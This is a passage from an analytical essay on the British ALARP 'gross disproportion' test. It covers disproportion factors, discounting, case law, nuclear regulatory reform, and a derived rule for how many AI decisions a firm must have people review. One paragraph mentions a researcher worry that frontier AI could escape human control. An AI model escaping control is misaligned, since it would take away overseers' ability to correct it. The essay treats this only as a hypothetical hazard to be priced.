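| HSE, note for inspectors | Risk close to broadly acceptable | At least 1, possibly 2 |
| HSE, note for inspectors | Risk at the edge of unacceptable | At least 10 |
| UKOPA | British pipelines | 10 |
| Irish energy regulator | Gas and petroleum | At least 2, with reasons for anything below 10 |

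The choice of F within this range can affect the decision more than what an engineer learns about the hazard. UKOPA gives four example measures with invented costs. On a suburban pipeline, the ratio is 4.1 for extra patrols and 3.4 for protective slabs over the pipe. On a rural pipeline, it is 10.1 for slabs and 24.9 for relaying the line with thicker pipe. If F is 10, the operator has to do more in the suburb, may refuse to relay the rural line, and should recheck its assumptions before deciding about the rural slabs. If F is 3, it could refuse all four measures.

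BP published a similar range in 1994 and has since revised it. According to Rushton, the company considered a measure worthwhile if it cost under $1 million per life saved, and not worthwhile above $10 million except in extraordinary circumstances. Valves to isolate undersea pipelines came to £80 million per life saved.

### A worked example with discounting

HSE illustrates the test with a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for another 25 years. Using the values HSE proposed at the time, the yearly benefit of removing the risk completely is:

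- deaths: 20 × £1,250,000 ÷ 100,000 = £250
- serious injuries: 40 × £140,000 ÷ 100,000 = £56
- slight injuries: 200 × £11,000 ÷ 100,000 = £22

This comes to £328 a year, or £8,200 over the life of the plant. HSE thinks a disproportion factor above 10 is unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £82,000. The sum is small for such a large disaster because the probability is so low.

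HSE's example leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to money the further in the future it is. The Treasury's rate for both costs and benefits is 3.5% a year. However, HSE assumes that people value safety more as they become richer, so the value of preventing a death grows by about 2% a year. The two effects partly cancel out, and the effective rate for safety benefits is 1.5%. (Both rates are lower for anything more than 30 years away.) The present value of £1 a year for n years at a rate of r is

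(1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

Over 25 years, £1 a year is worth £20.72 today at a discount rate of 1.5% and £16.48 at 3.5%. At 1.5%, preventing the explosion is therefore worth £328 × 20.72, or about £6,800, and the most the company might have to spend falls to £68,000.

Discounting can also change which measures the company has to take. Suppose that it could remove the risk either with a £75,000 shut-off system or with extra inspections that cost £3,600 a year:

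| Measure | Total cost, undiscounted | Ratio | Total cost, discounted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut-off system | £75,000 | 9.1 | £75,000 | 11.0 |
| Extra inspections | £90,000 | 11.0 | £59,300 | 8.7 |

If F is 10 and the company does not discount, it must accept the shut-off system and may refuse the inspections. If it discounts, the answers are reversed. Discounting at HSE's rates makes a measure easier to justify if its costs are spread over many years, as they are for human review of AI decisions, where most of the cost is wages.

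That advantage is overstated, because wages also tend to rise as a country gets richer. If the inspectors' pay also grows by 2% a year, the ratio for inspections goes back up to about 11. An analyst who assumes that the value of a life grows with incomes should assume the same for reviewers' salaries.

UKOPA describes its figures as discounted, but it only divides the cost of each measure by 40 years. Discounting at HSE's rates would raise the ratio for the rural slabs from 10.1 to between 13 and 14, so they would no longer be borderline.

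The ratio also depends on whether the company subtracts its own savings from the cost or adds them to the benefits. Suppose a £100,000 measure prevents £8,000 of harm to people and £20,000 of damage to the plant. HSE subtracts the £20,000 from the cost, which gives a ratio of 10. Adding it to the benefits would give a ratio of only 3.6. HSE accepts that some companies do this, but notes that it can bias the result in favour of safety, because F then multiplies the value of the equipment as well as that of the people.

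Updating the example to HSE's current figures, including £2,264,000 for a death, raises the discounted benefit to about £9,800. This is probably too low, because the current injury values are averages that include much milder injuries than an explosion would cause.

### The case for F = 1

An economist would question any F above 1. The official value of preventing a death is meant to measure what safety is worth to the people who receive it. Suppose a measure removes a 1 in 100,000 risk of death for each of 100,000 people. At HSE's current value, it is worth £22.64 to each of them. With F at 10, a company might have to spend as much as £226.40 per person. If the official value is right, almost everyone would prefer the £226.40 in cash. Social welfare is highest when F = 1, because the last pound spent on safety then buys a pound's worth of it.

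The same money might also save more lives elsewhere. The £22.64 million spent to prevent one death could have prevented ten deaths at £2.264 million each.

This second argument works best when there is a fixed budget. If a hospital has to pay for a safety measure with a ratio of 10, it has less to spend on treatment. The barrister Chris Elliott and the solicitor Mike Appleby point out that the National Health Service decides which treatments are cost-effective partly by what its budget allows. They argue that safety law cannot reasonably require a public body to spend money in conflict with Parliament's decisions. A private company that refuses a measure will probably not use the money to save lives elsewhere. The money goes to its owners, customers or staff, who might spend a little of it on their own safety. The simpler argument, that people would rather have the money, is therefore better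 for companies.

Both arguments depend on the benefit estimate being complete and accurate. Most of the reasons people give for a higher factor are reasons to doubt that it is.

### Uncertain estimates

Estimates of the risk of rare accidents are often badly wrong. But this uncertainty alone does not justify a higher disproportion factor, because an estimate may be too high as well as too low. The uncertainty matters when the possible errors are larger or more likely in one direction than in the other.

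Suppose an analyst thinks that the yearly chance of an explosion is equally likely to be 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000. The middle value is 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 27,000 because the highest value is so much larger than the other two. An analyst who uses the middle value will therefore understate the benefit by a factor of 3.7. This error is probably common, and the remedy is to use the average. An analyst who uses the average and also raises F because of the uncertainty corrects for it twice.

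HSE says that a ratio of 2 may not be significantly different from a ratio of 1 when the inputs are this rough. That supports giving safety the benefit of the doubt in close cases, but it does not support a factor of 10.

### Accidents that kill many people

HSE gives extra weight to hazards that could kill many people at once, such as a major explosion in a built-up area. In the chemical plant example, 20 deaths in one explosion count the same as 20 deaths in separate accidents. The calculation misses any extra amount people would pay to avoid the explosion, because the official value comes from questions about small risks to individuals. It also misses effects such as the loss of public trust in an industry. HSE's list of benefits already includes avoiding other consequences of a disaster, such as evacuation and decontamination, so these are not a reason to raise F.

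The factor is a clumsy way to allow for dread of disasters, since HSE also raises it when the risk to one individual is high. HSE applies a higher factor to a maintenance worker who does a dangerous job alone than to an office worker at the same site, even though someone working alone cannot be part of a mass accident. The best explanation is fairness. Someone who already bears a heavy risk seems to have a stronger claim to protection than someone who bears almost none, even if a measure would reduce both risks by the same amount. The factor allows for that claim, which a single VSL cannot represent.

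### Savings for one person and danger for another

When a company refuses a safety measure, it saves money and leaves its workers and neighbours exposed to the risk. HSE estimates that employers bear only about a twentieth of the cost of a fatal accident, so a company that counted only its own losses would spend far too little on safety.

Counting the full cost to society is enough to correct this, without using F. The remaining question is about consent. VSLs mostly measure what people would pay to reduce a risk, but people usually want more money to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it. If the neighbours of a chemical works have a right not to be endangered for somebody else's profit, the larger sum is the relevant one, and applying a factor above 1 is a rough way to allow for it.

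The Sizewell B figures fit this argument badly. The factor is up to 3 for workers, who are paid by the company that endangers them, but only 2 for members of the public at low risk. The size of the risk seems to have influenced these numbers more than who profits from it.

### The temptation to understate risk

The duty-holder usually does the calculation and would save money if the risk came out low. Rushton's slides for the pipeline operators included a joke from a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who compared risk data to a prisoner who will give any answer if tortured enough. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) warns that companies can exploit uncertain, subjective estimates to get the results they want.

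A high factor offers some protection against understated risks. With F at 10, a company that understates a risk by a factor of 5 still has to adopt any measure that is worth its full cost. But a dishonest company that knows F can understate the risk by a factor of 50, while an honest competitor pays for measures worth as little as a tenth of their price. Checking the estimates is a better remedy. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could verify them or require outside assessors. They also suggest having each assessor estimate only one step of a possible disaster, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate.

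### Correction or double caution?

In practice, HSE wants cautious estimates as well as a cautious F. When it reviews the benefits, it mainly checks whether the company has left any out or understated them. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of 3 and the company has not already used the most pessimistic ones, the ratio of costs to benefits must be at least 3 times F to persuade HSE. Each precaution is sensible on its own, but they multiply, so with F at 10 the company would need a ratio of at least 30, or about £68 million per death at the current value.

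For deaths, F and the VSL also multiply each other, so only their product affects the decision. A factor of 3 with a value of £2.3 million requires the same spending as a factor of 1 with a value of £6.9 million. The OECD's evidence suggests that the British value should be more than twice as high. A British factor of 2 or 3 may therefore mostly just correct for a low VSL, so a company that switches to a higher VSL has less reason to keep the factor.

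A factor of 10 is much harder to defend as a correction for something the calculation leaves out. It makes most sense when the people at risk are close to the limit of tolerable risk, never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from the activity. Applying it to every pipeline or AI system probably counts caution more than once. A company could reduce this double counting by using average estimates of probability, counting every kind of harm, and stating separately how much it has added for fairness or for fear of disasters.

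The high factors may also have less effect than they seem to. Rushton guessed in 2006 that cost-benefit analysis supported perhaps one in ten plausible proposals at hazardous sites. He thought the analysis might have done more for communication about risk than for safety.

### Does the law require "gross" disproportion?

Some lawyers doubt that the word "gross" belongs in the test. Elliott and Appleby note that the court in Edwards did not use the test to reach its decision, because Lord Justice Asquith found too little evidence about either the risk or the sacrifice. The House of Lords considered the phrase "reasonably practicable" again a few years later in Marshall v Gotham. None of the judges mentioned gross disproportion, and Lord Oaksey required only that the burden of a precaution be disproportionate.

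The doubt grew after the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), a case about knitting industry workers who had lost some of their hearing. The employers won by three judges to two, and Lord Mance, in the majority, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". O'Leary, in *Factory fit*, reads the majority as holding that the disproportion need not be gross, and the minority as holding that it must be.

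The remark may carry little weight as precedent. According to O'Leary, the majority had already decided that factories below a certain noise level were safe by the standards of the time, so the result for an average employer did not depend on how disproportionate the cost of ear protection was.

A later High Court judge kept the stricter test. *Walsh v CP Hart & Sons Ltd*, a note by the barristers' chambers Parklane Plowden on a 2020 appeal, describes how a delivery worker fell about a metre from the back of a lorry while its tail lift was down. The trial judge weighed the risk against the trouble of raising the lift and found for the employer. On appeal, Mr Justice Martin Spencer ruled that this balancing was not enough, because the employer had to show that the cost and difficulty "so substantially outweigh the quantum of risk" that the measure was not reasonably practicable. The employer's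 adoption of the measure after the accident did not help its case.

Elliott and Appleby would go much further in the other direction. They argue that a crime should require a worse lapse than a civil claim, and that a criminal court must be sure of guilt. They therefore suggest setting the civil threshold at the official value of preventing a death, then £1.5 million (in effect, F = 1), and the criminal threshold at about a third of that (F ≈ 1/3). It is reasonable to require a worse lapse for a crime, but the argument about being sure of guilt is hard to reconcile with section 40 of the 1974 Act, under which the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

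Unless Parliament or the Supreme Court settles the matter, a cautious company should assume that the disproportion has to be gross. It also shouldn't expect a court to accept a ratio as proof. Miller argues in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP* that predictive methods are too limited to provide such proof, and that only a well-reasoned argument is legally sound.

### Societal risk

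The examples so far have involved at most 20 deaths. For larger accidents, regulators look at societal risk, which is the relationship between how often accidents happen and how many people they kill or injure. Engineers draw it as an FN curve, where F stands for frequency, not the disproportion factor. For each number of casualties N, the curve shows how often an accident with at least that many casualties is expected. A plant might expect an accident that kills 10 or more people once in 10,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more once in a million years. The regulator or industry draws a second line on the same graph as a limit, and if the plant's curve is above it, the operator has to look for ways to reduce the risk.

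A limit on individual risk doesn't show how many people could die at once. If 10,000 people near a plant each have a 1 in a million chance of dying every year, the risk to each of them may look trivial. But this could mean an average of one death every hundred years, or one accident every million years that kills all 10,000.

Regulators disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. Some of this 100,000-fold difference may reflect the activities covered, but its size suggests that AI regulators have no settled view to copy.

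### Harms too large for the test

Some researchers worry that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, could escape human control or help terrorists acquire biological weapons. The ALARP test can be applied to an accident that kills thousands if someone can estimate its probability reasonably well, but it is much less useful when nobody knows the probability.

Suppose an AI system could cause a disaster that kills a billion people. At HSE's current value, the loss would be about £2.3 quadrillion. A safeguard that removes a 1 in a million chance of this disaster is worth about £2.3 billion. If the chance is 1 in a trillion, the safeguard is worth about £2,300. If an analyst has no data to choose between these probabilities, it hardly matters whether the disproportion factor F is 2 or 10.

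Koessler and colleagues explained in 2024 that such probabilities are hard to estimate because there were few past incidents to learn from and researchers poorly understood how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant knowledge was also divided between companies, which knew what their systems could do, and governments, which had the intelligence on possible attackers. The paper still recommended that companies set risk thresholds, which state how much risk is too much, but treat them as only one consideration among several. Companies would use them to help set capability thresholds, the abilities that trigger extra safeguards once a system has them. They would rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because testing what a system can do is easier than estimating how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

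The VSL has a separate problem when a disaster could kill most people, because it applies only to small risks and assumes a large population that can pool its payments and will mostly survive to benefit. Multiplying the OECD's world value of $2.7 million by 8 billion people gives about $22 quadrillion, nearly 200 times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay that sum, so it does not describe anyone's willingness to pay. The figure also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. How much they should count is an ethical question that we cannot answer by surveying people about road accidents or wages.

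Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, nevertheless apply ALARP to this kind of risk. They are writing about safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They observe that if releasing an AI model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They think ALARP eases this problem because whoever is responsible for the risk could decide that reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate, and release the model anyway.

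If the severity of a catastrophe really is infinite, the gross disproportion test would require the developer to adopt every safeguard that makes the catastrophe any less likely, including not releasing the model. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite, so the cost of each safeguard would be tiny compared with its benefit, whatever the value of F. To get any other result, the developer has to put a finite value on the catastrophe, and the answer then depends on that value and on a probability that nobody can measure.

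Feakins and colleagues have a stronger case when they recommend recording each hazard and what the developer has done about it throughout a system's life. A developer can use this record to show that it looked for further safeguards and adopted the cheap ones, but it still cannot calculate when to stop adding safeguards.

When a calculation cannot confidently rule out a measure, HSE's inspectors of hazardous installations apply the precautionary principle if there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote. They then expect measures that look reasonable on their face. This does not settle how much human review is enough for a system that could contribute to a catastrophe.

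The upper limit in the tolerability framework also applies before anyone weighs costs. Someone therefore has to decide what chance of a global catastrophe is tolerable before applying F, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators, not companies, the most legitimate bodies to make that decision.

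## Does the test lead to too much spending on safety?

Critics of the ALARP duty say it drives costs up without limit, because someone can always suggest another safeguard. Nuclear power is the best case for examining this claim, because HSE first wrote its tolerability framework for that industry, and Britain and the United States are now rewriting their nuclear rules.

In principle, the test limits required spending to F times the harm the activity would otherwise be expected to cause. A company has to adopt a measure only if it costs at most F times its benefit, and all the measures together cannot prevent more than the total harm. If a plant's risks amount to £100,000 of expected harm a year and F is 10, the test can never require more than £1 million a year. Any spending beyond that must have another cause, such as inflated estimates of the risk or "good practice" that nobody has weighed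 against its cost.

### What the British review found

The economist John Fingleton (2025) led a taskforce that took evidence from companies, regulators and campaign groups. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, he reported to the Prime Minister that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and that regulation was central to its decline in the field. He complained that companies and regulators applying ALARP concentrate on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable".

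One of his main examples is a target for radiation. The millisievert (mSv) is a unit of radiation dose. Under the linear no-threshold model, the international standard, risk rises in proportion to dose however small the dose is, and each mSv adds about 0.005% to a person's chance of dying of cancer. HSE treats a risk of death below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in Britain, combined the two figures:

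0.000001 ÷ 0.00005 per mSv = 0.02 mSv a year

This became ONR's objective for the dose to anyone outside a nuclear site. A transatlantic flight gives a passenger four times as much. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and the average in Cornwall is 8.3 mSv.

Officially, inspectors stop pressing for improvements once a company meets the objective, though the company must still go further if that is reasonably practicable. Fingleton found that inspectors and companies both treat the objective as a target. The regulator also lowered the dose objectives in 2006 to reflect lower average doses in the industry, although estimates of the risk had barely changed. When a regulator lowers its objectives for this reason, each improvement companies make leads to demands for further improvement.

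The comparison with Cornwall is weaker than it seems, because a small extra dose can still be worth avoiding where the natural dose is high, if the price is low enough. At HSE's current value for preventing a death, removing 0.02 mSv a year is worth about £2.26 a year for each person exposed. That could justify a modest measure near a large town, but not the redesign of a power station.

### Filters, ramps and the price of arguing

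Two more of Fingleton's examples concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi GE put forward for British approval. Some ONR inspectors objected to the position of the pool for spent fuel. They cited a 30 cm lift limit at Sizewell B as good practice, although Sizewell B has a fundamentally different design. One alternative was a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long, and some alternatives would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the dispute had taken significant time and money.

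Hitachi GE also added high-efficiency air filters to two ventilation systems. According to Fingleton, this expensive change made a difference of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the public limit of 1 mSv a year, the filters cut a neighbour's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 200 million. Suppose that 10,000 people each benefited by that much:

10,000 × £2,264,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = about £113 a year

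Even with F at 10, the company would have had to spend only about £1,130 a year. The filters might also have reduced the release from an accident, which this calculation leaves out. But if they were meant only to reduce releases during normal operation, the ALARP test did not require them.

Fingleton found that companies agree to such measures because they expect challenging the regulator to take more effort than adding the safeguard, and that some newcomers fear for their reputation. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so it has little financial reason to resist. Inspectors may also call a proposal inadequate without saying what would be adequate. The burden of proof in section 40 probably adds to the caution, since a company that has done more than necessary can defend itself more easily in court.

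Companies routinely estimate how much a measure would reduce the risk, but they seldom compare this with the cost in money, even though the comparison might support their case. Most of their ALARP arguments are qualitative. Fingleton wants them to use cost-benefit analysis more widely. He also reports that the Atomic Weapons Establishment, working under the existing law, saved about £94 million and nine months on a new facility after it pressed for proportionate earthquake protection.

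His most striking figures are £700 million to protect fish at the Hinkley Point C power station and £100 million for a tunnel to shield bats from a railway. He gives these as examples of what habitats rules can cost, and they have nothing to do with ALARP.

### How good is the evidence?

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026) that the review asserts regulation is too cautious without making the evidence easy to check. They also complain that it assumes the case for nuclear power without comparing it with the alternatives.

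The first objection is fair. Fingleton explains that the main text does not cite the evidence behind the case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. The examples show that over-application happens, but not how often. The second objection matters less here, because a filter that does almost nothing wastes money whether or not Britain should build the reactor.

Sophie Bolt (2026), in *Regulations & Accidents*, makes a broader case against reform on behalf of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. She says the rules exist because of the accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and expects cuts to make the industry more dangerous. Those accidents are a good argument for strict protection against large releases of radiation, but a weaker one for spending money to reduce tiny doses from normal operation.

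ONR, the regulator, acknowledges that in some cases industry's or regulators' interpretation of "so far as is reasonably practicable" has led to disproportionate outcomes. In its 2024 survey of stakeholders, which drew 150 responses, 75% agreed that its enforcement was proportionate to the breaches involved. That question was about penalties, so it doesn't cover the problem with the reactor design, which arose long before anyone could have broken a rule.

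### What Fingleton recommended

Fingleton made three recommendations that bear directly on the test:

- The government, not the regulators, should define which nuclear risks are tolerable. It should also direct regulators to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP, unless there are "strong and compelling reasons" to do otherwise.
- Regulators should review all their numerical targets, bring them into line with international levels, and leave it to companies to identify relevant good practice.
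- New regulations under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act should replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate.

The proportionality test would take account of the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm and the number of people affected, the cost, time and difficulty of the measure, and any official policy guidance. Another factor would be whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. The law firm Burges Salmon sees this as an attempt to act on Lord Mance's criticism of the gross disproportion test.

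This last recommendation would remove the extra weight on safety, but it would not make the law much clearer. A company would have to balance a list of considerations with no ratio or indication of how much each one counts. The recommendation also fits awkwardly with the call for more cost-benefit analysis, because a company that calculated a ratio of 2 would still not know whether it could refuse the measure.

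### What has changed so far

The UK government published *Ways of Working*, guidance on applying ALARP in the nuclear industry, on 26 November 2025, the same month as the review. Industry and regulators helped draft it, and it adds no new requirements for either.

 

The guidance has one overarching principle, which is to focus on optimisation and take an appropriate approach to risk. Nine supporting principles follow:

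1. Be flexible about how a company demonstrates ALARP.
2. Make sure that both sides understand how the regulator reaches its judgments.
3. Understand regulatory guidance, and be clear about its use.
4. Talk early and regularly.
5. Involve the right people, in clear roles.
6. Communicate clearly.
7. Take account of relevant earlier decisions.
8. Oversee people and processes.
9. Provide ways to get a second opinion or raise concerns.

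Most of this is advice on good working relations, but the UK government also warns that cautious assumptions can accumulate within one assessment, and it accepts order-of-magnitude estimates in place of detailed analysis. If a risk is hard to distinguish from everyday risks, that should help to settle when "enough evidence is enough".

The Chancellor accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations in principle, and the plan for carrying them out followed in March 2026, in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). On the ALARP test, the plan differs from what Fingleton proposed:

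| Subject | Fingleton's proposal | Government's plan | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable risk | Government definition, with a presumption that broadly acceptable risks are ALARP | Expert panel to report by June 2026, regulators to update their guidance | Over 90 days late at the end of September |
| Numerical targets | Full review | New guidance in December 2026 | Draft published in July |
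| Gross disproportion | Replace it with proportionality | Define it in legislation by the end of 2026 | May form part of a Nuclear Regulation Bill |

The UK government therefore intends to keep the word "grossly" and explain it. It also promises to maintain the level of protection and leave the legal dose limits unchanged. A definition might help, because the government's own summary of the case law gets the test backwards, describing measures as necessary unless the *benefit* is grossly disproportionate to the cost.

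None of this appears to have changed the legal test yet. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers suggest in *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* that the bill might cover tolerability and proportionality. In June 2026 a minister said that work on the bill was continuing (Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Power*, 2026). The figure for the late definitions comes from the Centre for British Progress, which found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, according to Dorjee Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026). The government aims to finish all the reforms by the end of 2027, subject to legislative timelines (World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) gives the same date).

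Regulatory practice is changing faster than the law. In its July draft, ONR (2026) renames its objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels" and tells inspectors not to seek further improvements once a site meets them. The draft raises the level for people outside the site from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year. Under the linear model, the new level corresponds to a risk of 1 in 200,000, five times HSE's broadly acceptable boundary. ONR bases the new figure partly on doses around nuclear sites and the accuracy of measurements. It will revisit the framework when the expert panel reports.

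### The American proposal

American nuclear operators must keep radiation doses within legal limits and as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed keeping the dose limits but replacing ALARA with a graded approach, in which the effort required depends on the size of the risk. ALARA still applies until the commission adopts a final rule.

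The proposal includes an example price of $5,200 for each person-rem averted, in 2014 dollars. A rem is 10 mSv, and a person-rem is one rem of dose added up over everyone exposed, such as 0.1 rem to each of ten people. The price comes from a VSL of $9 million and a risk of fatal cancer of about 5.8 in 10,000 per rem:

$9,000,000 × 0.00058 = $5,220, or about $5,200

Suppose a shield would spare 50 workers 0.1 rem each per year for ten years. It would avert 50 person-rem, which are worth $260,000 without discounting. An operator that used that value as a cut-off would buy the shield for $200,000 but not for $400,000, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, where F is 1. A British company with F at 2 would have to buy the shield at either price if it valued the dose in the same way.

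A published price needs regular updating. With the US Department of Transportation's current VSL of $14.2 million, the same calculation gives about $8,200 per person-rem. An operator that still used $5,200 would reject some measures that are worth their cost.

The push for change came from President Trump's executive order of May 2025, which told the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model. The order's main objection was that these lead to protection against doses below natural levels. But the price per person-rem itself depends on the linear model, because averting small doses would be worth nothing if they were harmless. Fingleton notes that some critics believe in a safe threshold, but that international radiation protection bodies still consider the linear model the best available tool, despite its uncertainty at low doses.

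Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, criticised the 2025 order for weakening independent oversight and warned that the industry would fail if it did not prioritise safety. The dose limits give this concern some support. An American worker may legally receive 5 rem a year, which carries a risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 345 on the NRC's figure. That is almost three times the level HSE considers unacceptable for workers. Reformers can reply that the limits remain in force and that, with a price on dose, operators would still have to make any reductions that are cheap. This is convincing only if the final rule requires operators to use the price, rather than merely allowing them to.

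### Is the test wrong, over-applied or too vague?

People who say that ALARP costs too much may be making any of three complaints, and each has a different remedy.

Some critics object to the test itself. They may oppose any F above 1 because they think people would rather have the money, or they may object to what the test leaves out. The UK government says that ALARP counts only the risk and sacrifice connected with the company's own business. This excludes the wider benefits of nuclear power, such as lower carbon emissions. Fingleton estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. The government plans to let ONR consider climate, growth and national security.

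Setting F at 1 would reduce the number of human checks on AI decisions that a company has to pay for, and counting wider benefits could reduce it further. If checking pipe scans halted a plant that supplied chlorine for drinking water, the chemical company would count its own lost production under the present test, but not the benefit its customers lost. A regulator that counted wider benefits would also have to count wider harms, such as the loss of public trust after an accident.

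The nuclear evidence best supports the complaint that people apply the test too cautiously. The filters seem to fail the existing test, and the Atomic Weapons Establishment made its savings without a change in the law. The Chancellor's letter to the industry was aimed at this problem. According to a UK Parliament transcript, it asked organisations how they would "increase their risk appetite within the law".

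A review duty could lead to overspending in the same way. A nervous company might have engineers check every scan because no manager wants to defend checking fewer, and inspectors might then treat its practice as the standard for everyone. The checks would continue out of habit even if the AI system improved. The remedy is to record what reviewers catch and drop the checks that prevent too little harm for their cost, without changing the legal test.

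The test's vagueness is a separate problem, and it could cause overspending in one industry and underspending in another. Nuclear companies face a powerful specialist regulator and little competition, so they tend to do more when they are unsure what the test requires. An AI company with many competitors and no inspector watching it has reason to do less.

Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a value for F, a value for each kind of harm, and a level of risk below which they would not ask for more review. The American price per person-rem is a useful figure of this kind, but it works because radiation doses are measured in a common unit with an accepted estimate of harm. Errors by AI systems have no such unit, since a missed pipe defect may be harmless or may kill several people. A company therefore has to estimate the harm from its own system's errors before it can put a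 price on catching them.

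## How would the test set a minimum for human review?

A firm can apply the gross disproportion test to each AI decision by comparing the cost of having a person check it with the harm the check should prevent. This sets a review floor, which means the firm must check every decision unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to that harm. The rule derived below applies the test to a new subject and is not existing law. Relevant good practice would still come first, and HSE does not accept a calculation as the sole argument in an ALARP decision.

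The rule uses six quantities:

- c is the cost of one review, including any delay to the firm's work, minus any savings.
- q is the chance that the decision causes the harm if nobody reviews it.
- d is the detection rate, the share of harmful errors that the reviewer catches and corrects.
- H is the money value of the harm.
- g is the expected harm that the review itself adds, in money, through delay and mistaken overrides.
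- F is the disproportion factor.

Without a review, the expected harm is q × H. A reviewer removes a share d of this and adds g, so the benefit of the review is q × d × H − g. The firm must therefore review the decision unless

c > F × (q × d × H − g)

If reviews add no harm, g is zero, and the inequality gives a threshold for q:

q* = c ÷ (F × d × H)

The firm has to review decisions with a risk of q* or more and may leave the others alone.

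With F at 1, this has the same form as a rule that Lonkar (2026) derives in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Under that rule, a person should check a figure if the check lowers the chance of an error by more than the cost of the check divided by the loss from an error. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, call this kind of comparison standard in research on when an AI system should hand a case to a person. The ALARP test adds the factor F and puts the burden of proof on the firm.

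### Thresholds for a risk of death

Suppose a review costs the chemical company £25, perhaps half an hour of an engineer's time, and engineers catch half the harmful errors. The harm is one death, which HSE values at £2,264,000. If an unreviewed error were certain to kill someone, a review would be worth half of that, or £1,132,000. With F at 1, spending £25 is justified if the risk of a death without review is at least 25 ÷ 1,132,000, or about 1 in 45,000.

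| Value of the death | F | Review decisions with a risk of at least |
|---|---|---|
| £2,264,000 (full cost to society) | 1 | 1 in 45,000 |
| £2,264,000 | 3 | 1 in 136,000 |
| £2,264,000 | 10 | 1 in 453,000 |
| £111,200 (employer's own cost) | 1 | 1 in 2,200 |

These are risks per decision, while HSE's three bands of tolerability use risks per person per year. A worker whose safety depends on 1,000 scans a year, each with a 1 in a million chance of killing them, faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. That is at the edge of the unacceptable band, even though the risk from each scan looks trivial.

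### A million decisions

The thresholds are more informative when a system makes many decisions of unequal risk. Suppose the company's AI system assesses a million scans. If nobody reviews them, 10,000 of them each carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of a death, 90,000 carry a risk of 1 in 100,000, and 900,000 carry a risk of 1 in a million. The company should then expect a total of 2.8 deaths.

| Risk per decision | Decisions | Deaths without review | Cost of reviewing them all | Deaths prevented | Cost ÷ benefit |
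|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.0 | £250,000 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.9 | £2.25 million | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 1 in a million | 900,000 | 0.9 | £22.5 million | 0.45 | 22 |

The last column shows the smallest F at which the company must review each group. The cost per death prevented rises from £500,000 in the first group to £5 million in the second and £50 million in the third.

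| Basis for the decision | Share reviewed | Cost | Deaths prevented | Deaths remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's own costs | None | £0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| HSE's value, F = 1 | 1% | £250,000 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| HSE's value, F = 3 or 10 | 10% | £2.5 million | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| US value, F = 1 | 10% | £2.5 million | 0.95 | 1.85 |

The last row uses the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million, which is about £10.8 million at the average 2025 exchange rate of $1.3192 to the pound, according to FRED's *U.S. Dollars to U.K. Pound Sterling Spot Exchange Rate*. With F at 1, which adds no weight for gross disproportion, the threshold is about 1 in 215,000, and the company reviews the same 10% of scans as it would with HSE's value and a factor of 3. If the company combined the American value with a factor of 10, it would have to review all one million scans.

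The minimum jumps from 1% to 10% when F passes 2.2. HSE's old rules of thumb fall on either side of this value, with a factor of 2 for members of the public at low risk and up to 3 for workers. A burst pipe could kill a worker or a member of the public, so the number of reviews could change tenfold depending on whom the company expects to be nearby. The jump is abrupt because the example has only three groups. A real system's risks would vary more smoothly, so the minimum would rise gradually with F.

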